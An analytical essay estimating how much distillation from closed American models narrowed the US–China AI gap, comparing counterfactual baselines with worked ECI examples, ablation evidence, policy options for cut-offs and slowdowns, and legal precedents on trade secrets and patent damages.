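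A closed teacher's advantage over the open alternatives shrinks as those alternatives improve, but grows if the frontier improves faster. On SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.7% in January 2026, and Opus 4.6, released in February, scored about 53%, judging by Microsoft's comparison. By late June the best open-weight score was 62.1%, and Fable 5 had reached 80.0%. The gap between the best closed and open teachers had grown from about 2 points to 18 in less than half a year, even though the open models had gained 11 points. Losing access to Claude would have set a lab back only slightly on this kind of work in February, but considerably more in June.

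The larger advantage may not have lasted long. Kimi K3, announced a day after Inkling, scored above Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's set of agentic benchmarks. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, seven weeks after Fable 5's launch. Any other lab could then train on a model that was at least as good on those tests. But if Kratsios is right that Moonshot built K3 with Fable 5's outputs, K3 would have been weaker without them, and other labs would have had to wait longer for a substitute.

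## One case worked under three baselines

Suppose a follower trails the leader by 5.3 months and gains 13.8 ECI points a year. In July, scaling01 estimated roughly these figures for Kimi K3's gap and for Moonshot's yearly progress. Every other input is assumed, only to show how the arithmetic works.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 5.3 months | scaling01's estimate |
| Follower's rate of progress | 13.8 points a year | scaling01's estimate |
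| Capability that frontier outputs added | 4 points | Assumption |
| Recovered by an open-weight teacher, if only this lab loses access | 2.5 points | Assumption |
| Recovered by an open-weight teacher, if every follower loses access | 1 point | Assumption |
| Recovered by human-written data | 3 points | Assumption |
| Delay while the lab obtains human-written data | 1.5 months | Assumption |

A rate of 13.8 points a year is 1.15 points a month. If both gaps run to the day the follower releases its model, a late release adds its whole delay to the gap, and

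lead erased = (points still missing) / 1.15 + (months of delay).

Strictly, the lead erased depends on the leader's rate of progress, not the follower's. The American frontier as a whole has risen by 14 points a year, so using either rate gives almost the same answer here.

Under the removal-only baseline, the lab loses 4 points and does nothing to recover them. At 1.15 points per month, that sets it back 4 / 1.15 = 3.5 months. Under the one-lab baseline, it can switch to an open-weight teacher, which leaves it 1.5 points short, or 1.3 months behind. Human-written data would leave it only 1 point short, or 0.9 months behind, but would also delay it by 1.5 months, for a total of 2.4 months. The lab therefore chooses the open-weight teacher.

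Under the all-labs baseline, the open teachers are weaker because their developers have also lost access to closed models. They recover only 1 point, which leaves a loss of 2.6 months. With human-written data the loss is still 2.4 months, so that route is now slightly faster.

| Baseline | Best replacement | Lead erased | Counterfactual gap | Lead erased as a share of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
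| Removal-only | None | 3.5 months | 8.8 months | 40% |
| One-lab | Open-weight teacher | 1.3 months | 6.6 months | 20% |
| All-labs | Human-written data | 2.4 months | 7.7 months | 31% |

The follower and its model are the same in every row, yet the largest estimate is 2.7 times the smallest. The example lets the lab use only one substitute, so a lab that combined an open teacher with human-written data might lose less than the 1.3 or 2.4 months estimated here.

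### Changing one input at a time

If the leader is Anthropic, which scaling01 found was gaining 25 points a year, the same 4 points equal 1.9 months of progress instead of 3.5. The model is weaker by the same amount, but a leader that improves faster gains those 4 points in less time.

The leader's actual releases give a similar figure. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, so without the 4 points it would have scored 153.3. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, a score between 152 and 153, and OpenAI's models had passed 157.3 by early March. Interpolating between releases suggests that the American frontier took about two months to climb from 153.3 to 157.3. The scores may come from different editions of the index, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that 3.5 months is too high for that period.

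The next table changes one input at a time, and the lab chooses its best substitute again each time. In the rows that change the points added, each substitute recovers the same fraction of the loss as before.

| Change | Removal-only | One-lab | All-labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Observed gap is 3.1 months | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Leader's rate of 25 points a year | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
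| Frontier outputs added 2 points | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Frontier outputs added 8 points | 7.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Human-written data arrives at once | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Human-written data takes 3 months | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The number of points that frontier outputs added matters most. Nobody has measured it, and it could easily be half or twice what the example assumes. Doubling it doubles the removal-only figure. Halving the rate of progress would do the same, but the plausible rates differ by a factor of less than two.

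### How good the inputs are

The observed gap doesn't affect the months erased, because it appears in both halves of the subtraction, but it does affect the percentage. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, and with that gap the removal-only share would be 62% instead of 40%. With Epoch AI's long-run average gap of seven months, it would be 33%. The share of China's position attributed to distillation can therefore nearly double or halve with the choice of index, even if the estimate of distillation's effect stays the same.

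The measured rate of progress varies between labs. scaling01 found 14.3 points a year for OpenAI and 16.2 for Z.ai, which would make the 4 points worth 3.4 and 3.0 months. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States. Sources of the second group include distillation, smuggled chips, training environments bought from American firms, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as tools. A measured rate combines the effects of all of these, but the example removes only distillation.

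The best available check on the 4-point figure is to convert the compute that distillation saves into ECI points. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs several times over. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a threefold saving is worth about 4 months of frontier progress, or 4.7 ECI points at 14 points a year. A twofold saving would be worth 3 points, and the sixfold saving that Epoch AI treats as an upper bound for Olmo 3 would be worth between 7 and 8. So 4 points is a reasonable guess, but this evidence could support anything from 3 to 8, and it comes from different labs and older models.

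In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert gives reasons to choose a lower number. He argues that fine-tuning, where distillation helps most, contributes less to a model's final performance than it used to, and that Fable 5 came out too late for distillation from it to have affected Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

Lambert thinks distillation is most valuable when a model enters a new subject. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. Answers from a frontier model could give a lab its first worked solutions in such a subject. The resulting gain might be large on CritPt but hardly visible on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, so 4 points on ECI could reflect a decisive gain in one subject and almost none elsewhere.

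An open teacher may recover more than the assumed 2.5 points. According to Lambert, the teams behind the leading fully open work on fine-tuning for reasoning have struggled to get good results from the most capable teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often works best as the teacher. He also says that good prompts are now often the hardest part of the dataset to obtain. A lab that loses access to Claude still has its prompts and can give them to another model. If the open teacher were as good as Claude, the one-lab figure would be zero.

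The least certain input is how much an open teacher recovers when every follower loses access, because nobody knows how much of GLM-5.2's or Kimi K2.5's skill came from closed models. The other assumptions still keep the answer between 1.3 and 2.4 months, as long as human-written data is available on the assumed terms. If none of the open models' skill came from closed ones, the all-labs figure equals the one-lab figure of 1.3 months. If so much of it did that the open models would be useless as teachers, the lab turns to human-written data and loses 2.4 months.

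Those terms are doubtful, because the 1.5-month delay is only the midpoint of the one or two months that resold American datasets reportedly take to become available. It leaves out the time to choose a dataset, agree a price and train on it. If the delay is longer than about 1.7 months, the weakened open teachers become the better choice again, and the all-labs figure settles at 2.6 months. The figure would also be 2.6 months if Washington stopped American vendors from selling data to Chinese labs. The delay counts in full only because the example measures the gap at release. On any day after both versions of the model had come out, the one trained on human-written data would be just 1 point weaker, a loss of 0.9 months.

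### Why nobody has measured the 4 points

The paired training runs that CNAS describes would settle the removal-only figure, but outsiders don't have the lab's baseline model, its private data or the distilled data, all of which they would need. Even the American companies that supplied the distilled data have only pieces of it, because a lab can access the same model through its developer and several cloud providers. CNAS also cites an Epoch AI projection that such runs, which already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The result might also be out of date by the time the runs finished, because labs keep changing how they use a teacher model.

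Comparing finished models takes fewer resources, but the results are ambiguous. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests such as SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, because technical skills may be easier to extract. But a lab that concentrated a limited budget on commercially useful skills would show the same pattern without distillation.

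A Chinese lab has all three inputs for its own models and could run the comparison, at least on a small scale, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

### What an ablation can show

Training the same model with and without frontier outputs would replace the assumed 4 points with a measurement. This is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one ingredient, keep everything else the same and measure the drop in performance. It would supply just the removal-only figure, because it would not show what the lab would have done without those outputs.

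To estimate the one-lab figure, researchers would need a third run in which the lab trains on its best substitute and adjusts the rest of its recipe to suit. For the all-labs figure, they would also have to train a version of GLM-5.2 with no frontier outputs anywhere in its history and use it as the teacher. That would mean rebuilding, without frontier outputs, any other open model that GLM-5.2 had learned from. None of these runs would measure the delay in obtaining human-written data, because that delay comes before training starts.

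A small experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on either plain questions and answers or reasoning written by a closed model.

| Training data | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
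| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |

On MATH, fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning raised the student's score by 15.3 percentage points compared with no fine-tuning, but by only 5.1 compared with fine-tuning on questions and answers, which a lab can get without a closed model. Gemini's reasoning added 11.1 points by the first comparison and less than 1 by the second. On GSM8K, Claude's reasoning added about 50 points by either comparison. The student is tiny and started from almost nothing, so these gains are a poor guide to how much a model like Kimi K3 would gain. But how much a closed model's outputs add beyond what a lab could get without them can vary greatly from one test to another, and a study with only one control group could miss this.

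An ablation also shows only how well one training method uses a teacher's outputs. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model whose answers averaged only 247 tokens. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student's answers became shorter, and it scored below its untrained version from the start and almost zero by the end of training. With two other methods and the same teacher, its scores stayed level or rose slightly. An analyst who tried only ordinary fine-tuning would conclude that the closed model's outputs were harmful, even though a Chinese lab that had spent months finding a better method might be gaining from them.

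### Partial evidence

CNAS proposes three kinds of research that would help without settling the question, and each bears on a different input.

Controlled distillation experiments that extend the measurements Epoch AI collected would narrow the range for the 4 points. CNAS wants reference points across several methods and model sizes, and accepts that they may not generalise perfectly to large training runs. Including a group trained on an open teacher's answers in each experiment would also let researchers estimate the 2.5 points.

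CNAS also suggests studying what Chinese developers write and say to one another, since this could show which substitutes they have tried and how they rate them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* similarly examines published papers and finds a "deliberate, premeditated effort" to distil frontier reasoning. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show how much any model improved.

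The remaining proposal is to map the companies that resell access to American models in China, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has begun to do. This would give a better estimate of the total volume, which the American companies see only in part, and of the prices buyers pay. Prices can't be converted into ECI points, but they help in judging what can be inferred from the labs' willingness to pay.

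### What the firms' behaviour shows

CNAS argues that capable firms in a cutthroat market would not keep distilling if it didn't help them. The argument is stronger because a lab that comes back for more answers has had the chance to train on the first ones and see how much they helped.

This supports the view that the benefit exceeded the cost, but the comparison that matters to a firm includes its alternatives. A lab prefers distillation when

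value of distilling − cost of distilling > value of the best substitute − cost of that substitute.

Suppose human-written data would cost $10 million and a rival's answers cost $2 million. If both improve the model by 3 points, the lab will choose the rival's answers and save $8 million. It would make the same choice if the answers were slightly worse. Under the one-lab baseline, distillation has erased no lead in either case, because human-written data would have improved the model at least as much.

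This is roughly what Beren thinks happens. CNAS could fairly answer that the savings pay for chips or staff, which also improve the model. But the benefit then depends on how the lab spends them, and a Chinese lab that can't buy more chips may not be able to turn money into capability quickly.

If Interconnected is right that independent labs distil because they lack other data, heavy distillation suggests that a lab has poor substitutes. That would raise its one-lab figure towards the removal-only figure. Alibaba's alleged campaign is the obvious exception.

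Some of the activity may not reflect a firm's considered judgement. Lambert guesses in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges came from a small team that much of the company's training organisation didn't know about. A lab can run many experiments of that size and expect most of them to fail.

Competition inside China weakens the inference further. A lab that gains two weeks on its domestic rivals may win customers and investors, so distillation can be worth paying for even when it doesn't improve the country's best model. A low price doesn't show that the gain was small either, since a lab might get six months of progress for only $2 million.

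## Which baseline fits which decision

The worked case put the lead erased at 1.3, 2.4 or 3.5 months for the same follower and the same model, depending on the baseline. None of those figures is wrong. An official considering cutting off access to American models, a government considering slowing its own labs, a judge setting damages and a historian assigning credit may all ask how much distillation mattered, but each needs a different comparison.

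### Cutting off access now

An official deciding whether to cut Chinese labs off from the outputs of leading models needs a comparison that starts today, assumes every follower loses access, and allows for how the followers would adapt. The effect of the policy is the gap at some later date with the cut-off, minus the gap on that date without it. Estimates of the lead erased since 2023 don't measure this, because they include what Chinese labs have already learned, which a cut-off can't take back.

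The effect of a cut-off starts at zero and grows. Suppose again that a follower gains 13.8 ECI points a year with frontier outputs and 10 without them. Its best model would be 1.9 points weaker after six months than it would otherwise have been, and 3.8 points weaker after a year. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, those shortfalls would widen the gap by 1.6 and 3.3 months. The gap would stay 3.3 months wider if the follower needed that year to find good substitutes and then returned to its old pace, but it would be 6.5 months wider after two years if the follower never found any.

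Anthropic predicts that curbing distillation "can materially extend a democratic lead in the coming months and years", but does not quantify "materially". Lambert and some other researchers who train models expect little change.

The two sides differ mainly over whether the loss would compound or fade. Wildeford and his co-author Theo Bearman argue that it would compound because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a country that closes the gap by distilling enters that loop from "a stronger starting position than its independent capabilities would allow". The other side argues that the loss would fade as labs built the data operations they had skipped. Some loss seems likely over the first few months, but the evidence is too thin to favour either side over several years.

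Even a real cut-off might not settle the argument quickly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 extends about 2.5 points on either side of its score. A shortfall of 1.9 points after six months would fall within that margin, and one of 3.8 points after a year would be hard to detect in any single model.

No cut-off would be complete. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, new fraudulent accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The realistic choice is between today's volume of extraction and a smaller one, which might serve the followers almost as well because of diminishing returns.

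Just Security concedes that the uplift from a campaign "is difficult to measure from the outside" but still recommends sanctions, beginning with the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. A firm can be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Server logs might meet that test without an estimate of how many months of the lead were lost. But deciding whether sanctions are worth the risk of retaliation, such as new Chinese limits on critical minerals, requires a forecast of what they would achieve.

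Published forecasts seldom isolate distillation. In the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, and names export controls, the state of China's own chips and a distillation crackdown together. If nine months is the total gap, it is only two months more than the average Epoch AI has measured since 2023. If it is an addition to the present gap, the gap would more than double. Either way, the number doesn't show what the crackdown would do alone.

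### If the American labs slowed down

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The usual objection is that China would overtake the United States.

Some people answer the objection by pointing to the present gap. In November, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) argued that the race is not that tight, so a slowdown of about a month would not risk the American lead. A commenter's figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro six months behind on ECI, since GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded its score on 23 April. The argument is sound for a one-month slowdown, because the follower would have to make up six months of progress in that month, but it is little help in judging a slowdown of a year.

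To assess a slowdown by American companies, tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would look like during it, rather than how many months Chinese models are behind. They therefore separate capabilities that Chinese labs developed themselves from those derived from the United States. A lab that relies on its own chips and researchers could keep its pace during a slowdown, but one that relies on American models would run out of better ones to learn from.

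*America First*, an essay published after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, says two popular views are in tension. One is that the United States can't slow down without a treaty because China would take over. The other is that Chinese labs have kept up by borrowing from public American models. If the second is right, slowing the development of those models might slow both countries without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts the same effect as one benefit of slowing down, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

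An invented example shows how much the follower's own rate of improvement matters. The leader is 5 ECI points ahead and stops improving for a year. The follower gains 13.8 points a year as long as it has a stronger American model to learn from. Once it catches up or loses access, it improves at the rate it can manage without frontier outputs. The table shows where the follower stands at the end of the year.

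| Follower's pace without frontier outputs | Leader's models stay on sale | Followers lose access when the pause begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 6.4 points ahead | 5 points ahead |
| 4 points a year | 2.6 points ahead | 1 point behind |

If the leader's models stay on sale during the pause, the follower catches up after 4.3 months whatever its own pace, because the pause doesn't make existing models any less useful for distillation. Dependence on American outputs slows the follower only after that. So the *America First* argument works best for a long slowdown that begins with a large lead, or for one that comes with a cut-off of access to the models. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the American contributions because its influence is plausibly significant relative to how fixable it is.

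The lead that distillation has erased so far can't replace this forecast. If frontier outputs have added 4 points to a follower's model, the lab may have gained them in one year or over three. Without them, it would have improved by 9.8 points a year in the first case and about 12.5 in the second. The past figure also leaves out other things a follower gets from a leader that keeps advancing, such as proof that a method works. The follower would lose these too in a pause, so it might slow by more than the loss of the outputs alone suggests.

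The usual way of counting months is also misleading when the leader pauses. In the example, the follower matches the leader after 4.3 months. The backward-looking gap that day is still 4.3 months, because the leader reached that level 4.3 months earlier, even though it no longer has anything better and the follower may be ahead a day later. The gap in index points, or a forecast of when the follower will catch up, would give a better warning.

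The form of the slowdown also matters. *America First* notes that companies could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal progress as much, which would deprive followers of teacher models while preserving the American lead. Lifland and colleagues, who are concerned about the risk from the most capable systems, would begin with a pause that covers internal models. Another of their options would require companies to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, to serve outside customers, which would slow research but leave followers with plenty of models to query.

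Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the lead in months matters less than the lead in compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's research speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that the lead in capability is "functionally illusory" if China can take much or all of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and algorithms. On this account, a slowdown would be useful partly because it gives labs time to stop theft.

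In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles, when the United States was well ahead. Wildeford and Bearman had used the same comparison to warn that distillation makes Chinese capabilities look more independent than they are. The comparison supports slowing down only if Chinese developers would struggle without American help, and nobody has measured how much they would.

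### What a court would compensate

Judges often have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and they have worked out rules for doing it. Two American cases, one about trade secrets and one about patents, show how much depends on the choice of baseline. Neither decided anything about AI, so they serve here as comparisons.

The trade-secret case is the Ninth Circuit's *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965). Mincom, a division of Minnesota Mining, spent four years developing a tape recorder that kept unusually exact time. The head of the project left in 1962, helped found Winston Research and hired many of Mincom's technicians. Winston built an equally accurate machine in about 14 months. The trial court barred Winston from using Mincom's secrets for two years. Mincom pointed to the difference in development time and wanted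 a permanent ban, or at least three years after the appeal. Winston wanted no ban because the secrets were becoming public as Mincom sold its machines.

The appeals court upheld the two-year ban. It reasoned that the ban should last about as long as an honest competitor would need to build such a machine once the secrets were public. That would cancel Winston's head start and put Mincom roughly where it would have been without the breach. The court took the 14 months Winston had taken as a fair measure of that time. It thought the trial judge had presumably added the rest because strangers would need time to work out how the machine was built, and because Winston had delayed Mincom by hiring its staff.

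The honest competitor in this comparison can buy a Mincom machine and take it apart, so it doesn't start from nothing. Anyone who measures the gain from distillation by what it would cost to build Claude from scratch is making the same argument Mincom made with its four years. Under the court's approach, the baseline would instead be a lab that has no illicit access but can use published papers, open-weight models and anything else the law allows.

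The court also protected only part of what Winston's engineers had learned. Their general approach followed from well-known physics, so only the exact specifications counted as secret. The trial judge had forbidden them to use their knowledge of "what not to do", but the appeals court removed that ban because engineers can't keep such knowledge out of their work. Winston could therefore keep using it, even though avoiding dead ends may be one of the larger reductions in research effort.

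The patent case concerns maltodextrins, food additives made from starch. Grain Processing owned a patent on one variety, and American Maize sold an infringing version for years. After losing in court again in 1991, American Maize switched to a process that used a second enzyme. The new process took two weeks to perfect, cost 2.3% more, and made a product that customers couldn't tell from the old one. Grain Processing asked for the profits it had lost, since the two companies were the only significant suppliers, and for a 28% royalty on any sales the lost profits didn't cover. The trial court awarded a 3% royalty and no lost profits.

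The Federal Circuit upheld that award in *Grain Processing Corporation v. American Maize-Products Company* (1999), holding that a fair reconstruction of the market without infringement must include "alternative actions the infringer foreseeably would have undertaken had he not infringed". Grain Processing had in effect used a removal-only baseline, in which the infringing product disappears from the market and its buyers switch to Grain Processing. The court used something close to a one-lab baseline, in which American Maize spends two weeks changing its production process and keeps its customers.

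The Federal Circuit would not count a substitute that was "only theoretically possible." If a substitute wasn't on the market at the time, a court may presume that it wasn't available, and the infringer has to prove otherwise. American Maize could show that it had the enzyme, the equipment and the know-how throughout.

Estimates of distillation would benefit from the same test of whether a substitute was available at the time. An open-weight model that a lab could have downloaded on the day it began training would pass. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, would fail for a model that finished training in February, and a Chinese industry of expert data vendors might fail too, because it hardly exists yet. In patent law, the substitute must also not infringe. The equivalent question for distillation is whether an open model's own skill came from closed models, which the all-labs baseline addresses.

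Hausman, Leonard and Sidak (2007) argue in *Patent Damages and Real Options* that the courts' treatment of alternatives weakens the incentive to innovate. A company might use someone else's invention for years, knowing that if it lost in court it would owe little more than the cost of the alternative it had passed over. The Federal Circuit answered this concern by saying that a royalty is the minimum in any case, and that nobody had accused American Maize of infringing wilfully. The rule survives, and Klarquist's *Lost Profits*, a guide for defendants in patent cases, still lists it beside decisions from 2025.

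A lab that distilled Claude when an equally good open model was available would be in much the same position as American Maize. It would not have erased any lead, but it could still owe something for what it used. The comparison is harder to make for the lab's conduct, because the Chinese labs are accused of deliberately using false accounts.

A court would probably never reach the question of damages. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, objects to calling distillation theft. Copyright protects a model's software, which distillation doesn't copy, but not its answers, which have no human author. Patents fit poorly because training on answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade-secret law protects only information a company keeps secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

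Sokhansanj considers the best opposing argument, that thousands of coordinated accounts extract more than any ordinary customer could. One appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code, and Sokhansanj thinks a claim over distillation would very probably fail under current law. Just Security, which favours sanctions, also treats the trade-secret question as novel and unsettled.

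### Whose achievement is the model?

Someone asking how much of Kimi K3 is Moonshot's own work wants to know what contributed to the model, so it hardly matters what Moonshot could have used instead of Claude's answers. Those answers can have contributed without erasing any of the lead, if a substitute would have worked just as well.

A small contribution can also make a large difference. A few thousand worked solutions might be a tiny share of a lab's training data and still be what allows its model to begin learning a long task by itself. Nearly all of the resulting skill is the lab's own if we count tokens, but the lab owes it to the teacher model if we ask what would have happened without those solutions. *America First* proposes a new metric, the proportion of a release by a non-American lab that is "downstream" of American models, and its value would depend heavily on which method we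 used.

*America First* also credits Chinese labs with several techniques that have become central to American models. Sokhansanj similarly points out that American companies trained on the commons of human knowledge and have benefited from published research and open-source software. A full account of who contributed to Kimi K3 would include Moonshot's engineers, the people who wrote the text it learned from, earlier researchers in both countries, and any Claude model whose answers Moonshot used.

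How much credit Claude deserves for a lab's progress is a poor guide to how the lab would do without it. Wildeford and Bearman are right that a lab that has trained on Claude's answers looks more independent than its history warrants. But whether the lab would falter without Claude depends on its substitutes. If those are good, a planner who discounted the lab's abilities because of where they came from would underestimate it, which is the opposite of the mistake made over Soviet missiles.

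### What a claim must state

"Distillation erased months of the American lead" is too vague to check. A version specific enough to debate might be that if all Chinese labs had lost all access to the outputs of closed American models on 1 January 2026, but could still use any other data they could buy or make, the best Chinese model on 1 December 2026 would have been three months further behind on ECI than it actually was. The lag is measured back to the first American model with an equal score.

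The three months are invented, and nobody can observe the world they describe. But a critic could dispute the size of the gain, the quality of the substitutes or the choice of index, and a new experiment could show that the figure is too high or too low. A claim of this kind has to state:

- which outputs it removes: everything from closed models, one company's answers, or only what labs obtained by fraud
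- which labs lose them
- the date on which they lose them, and the date on which the comparison ends
- what the labs may use instead, and how long they have to adapt
- whether it measures time, compute or research effort
- which index or set of tests it uses, and how it counts the gap
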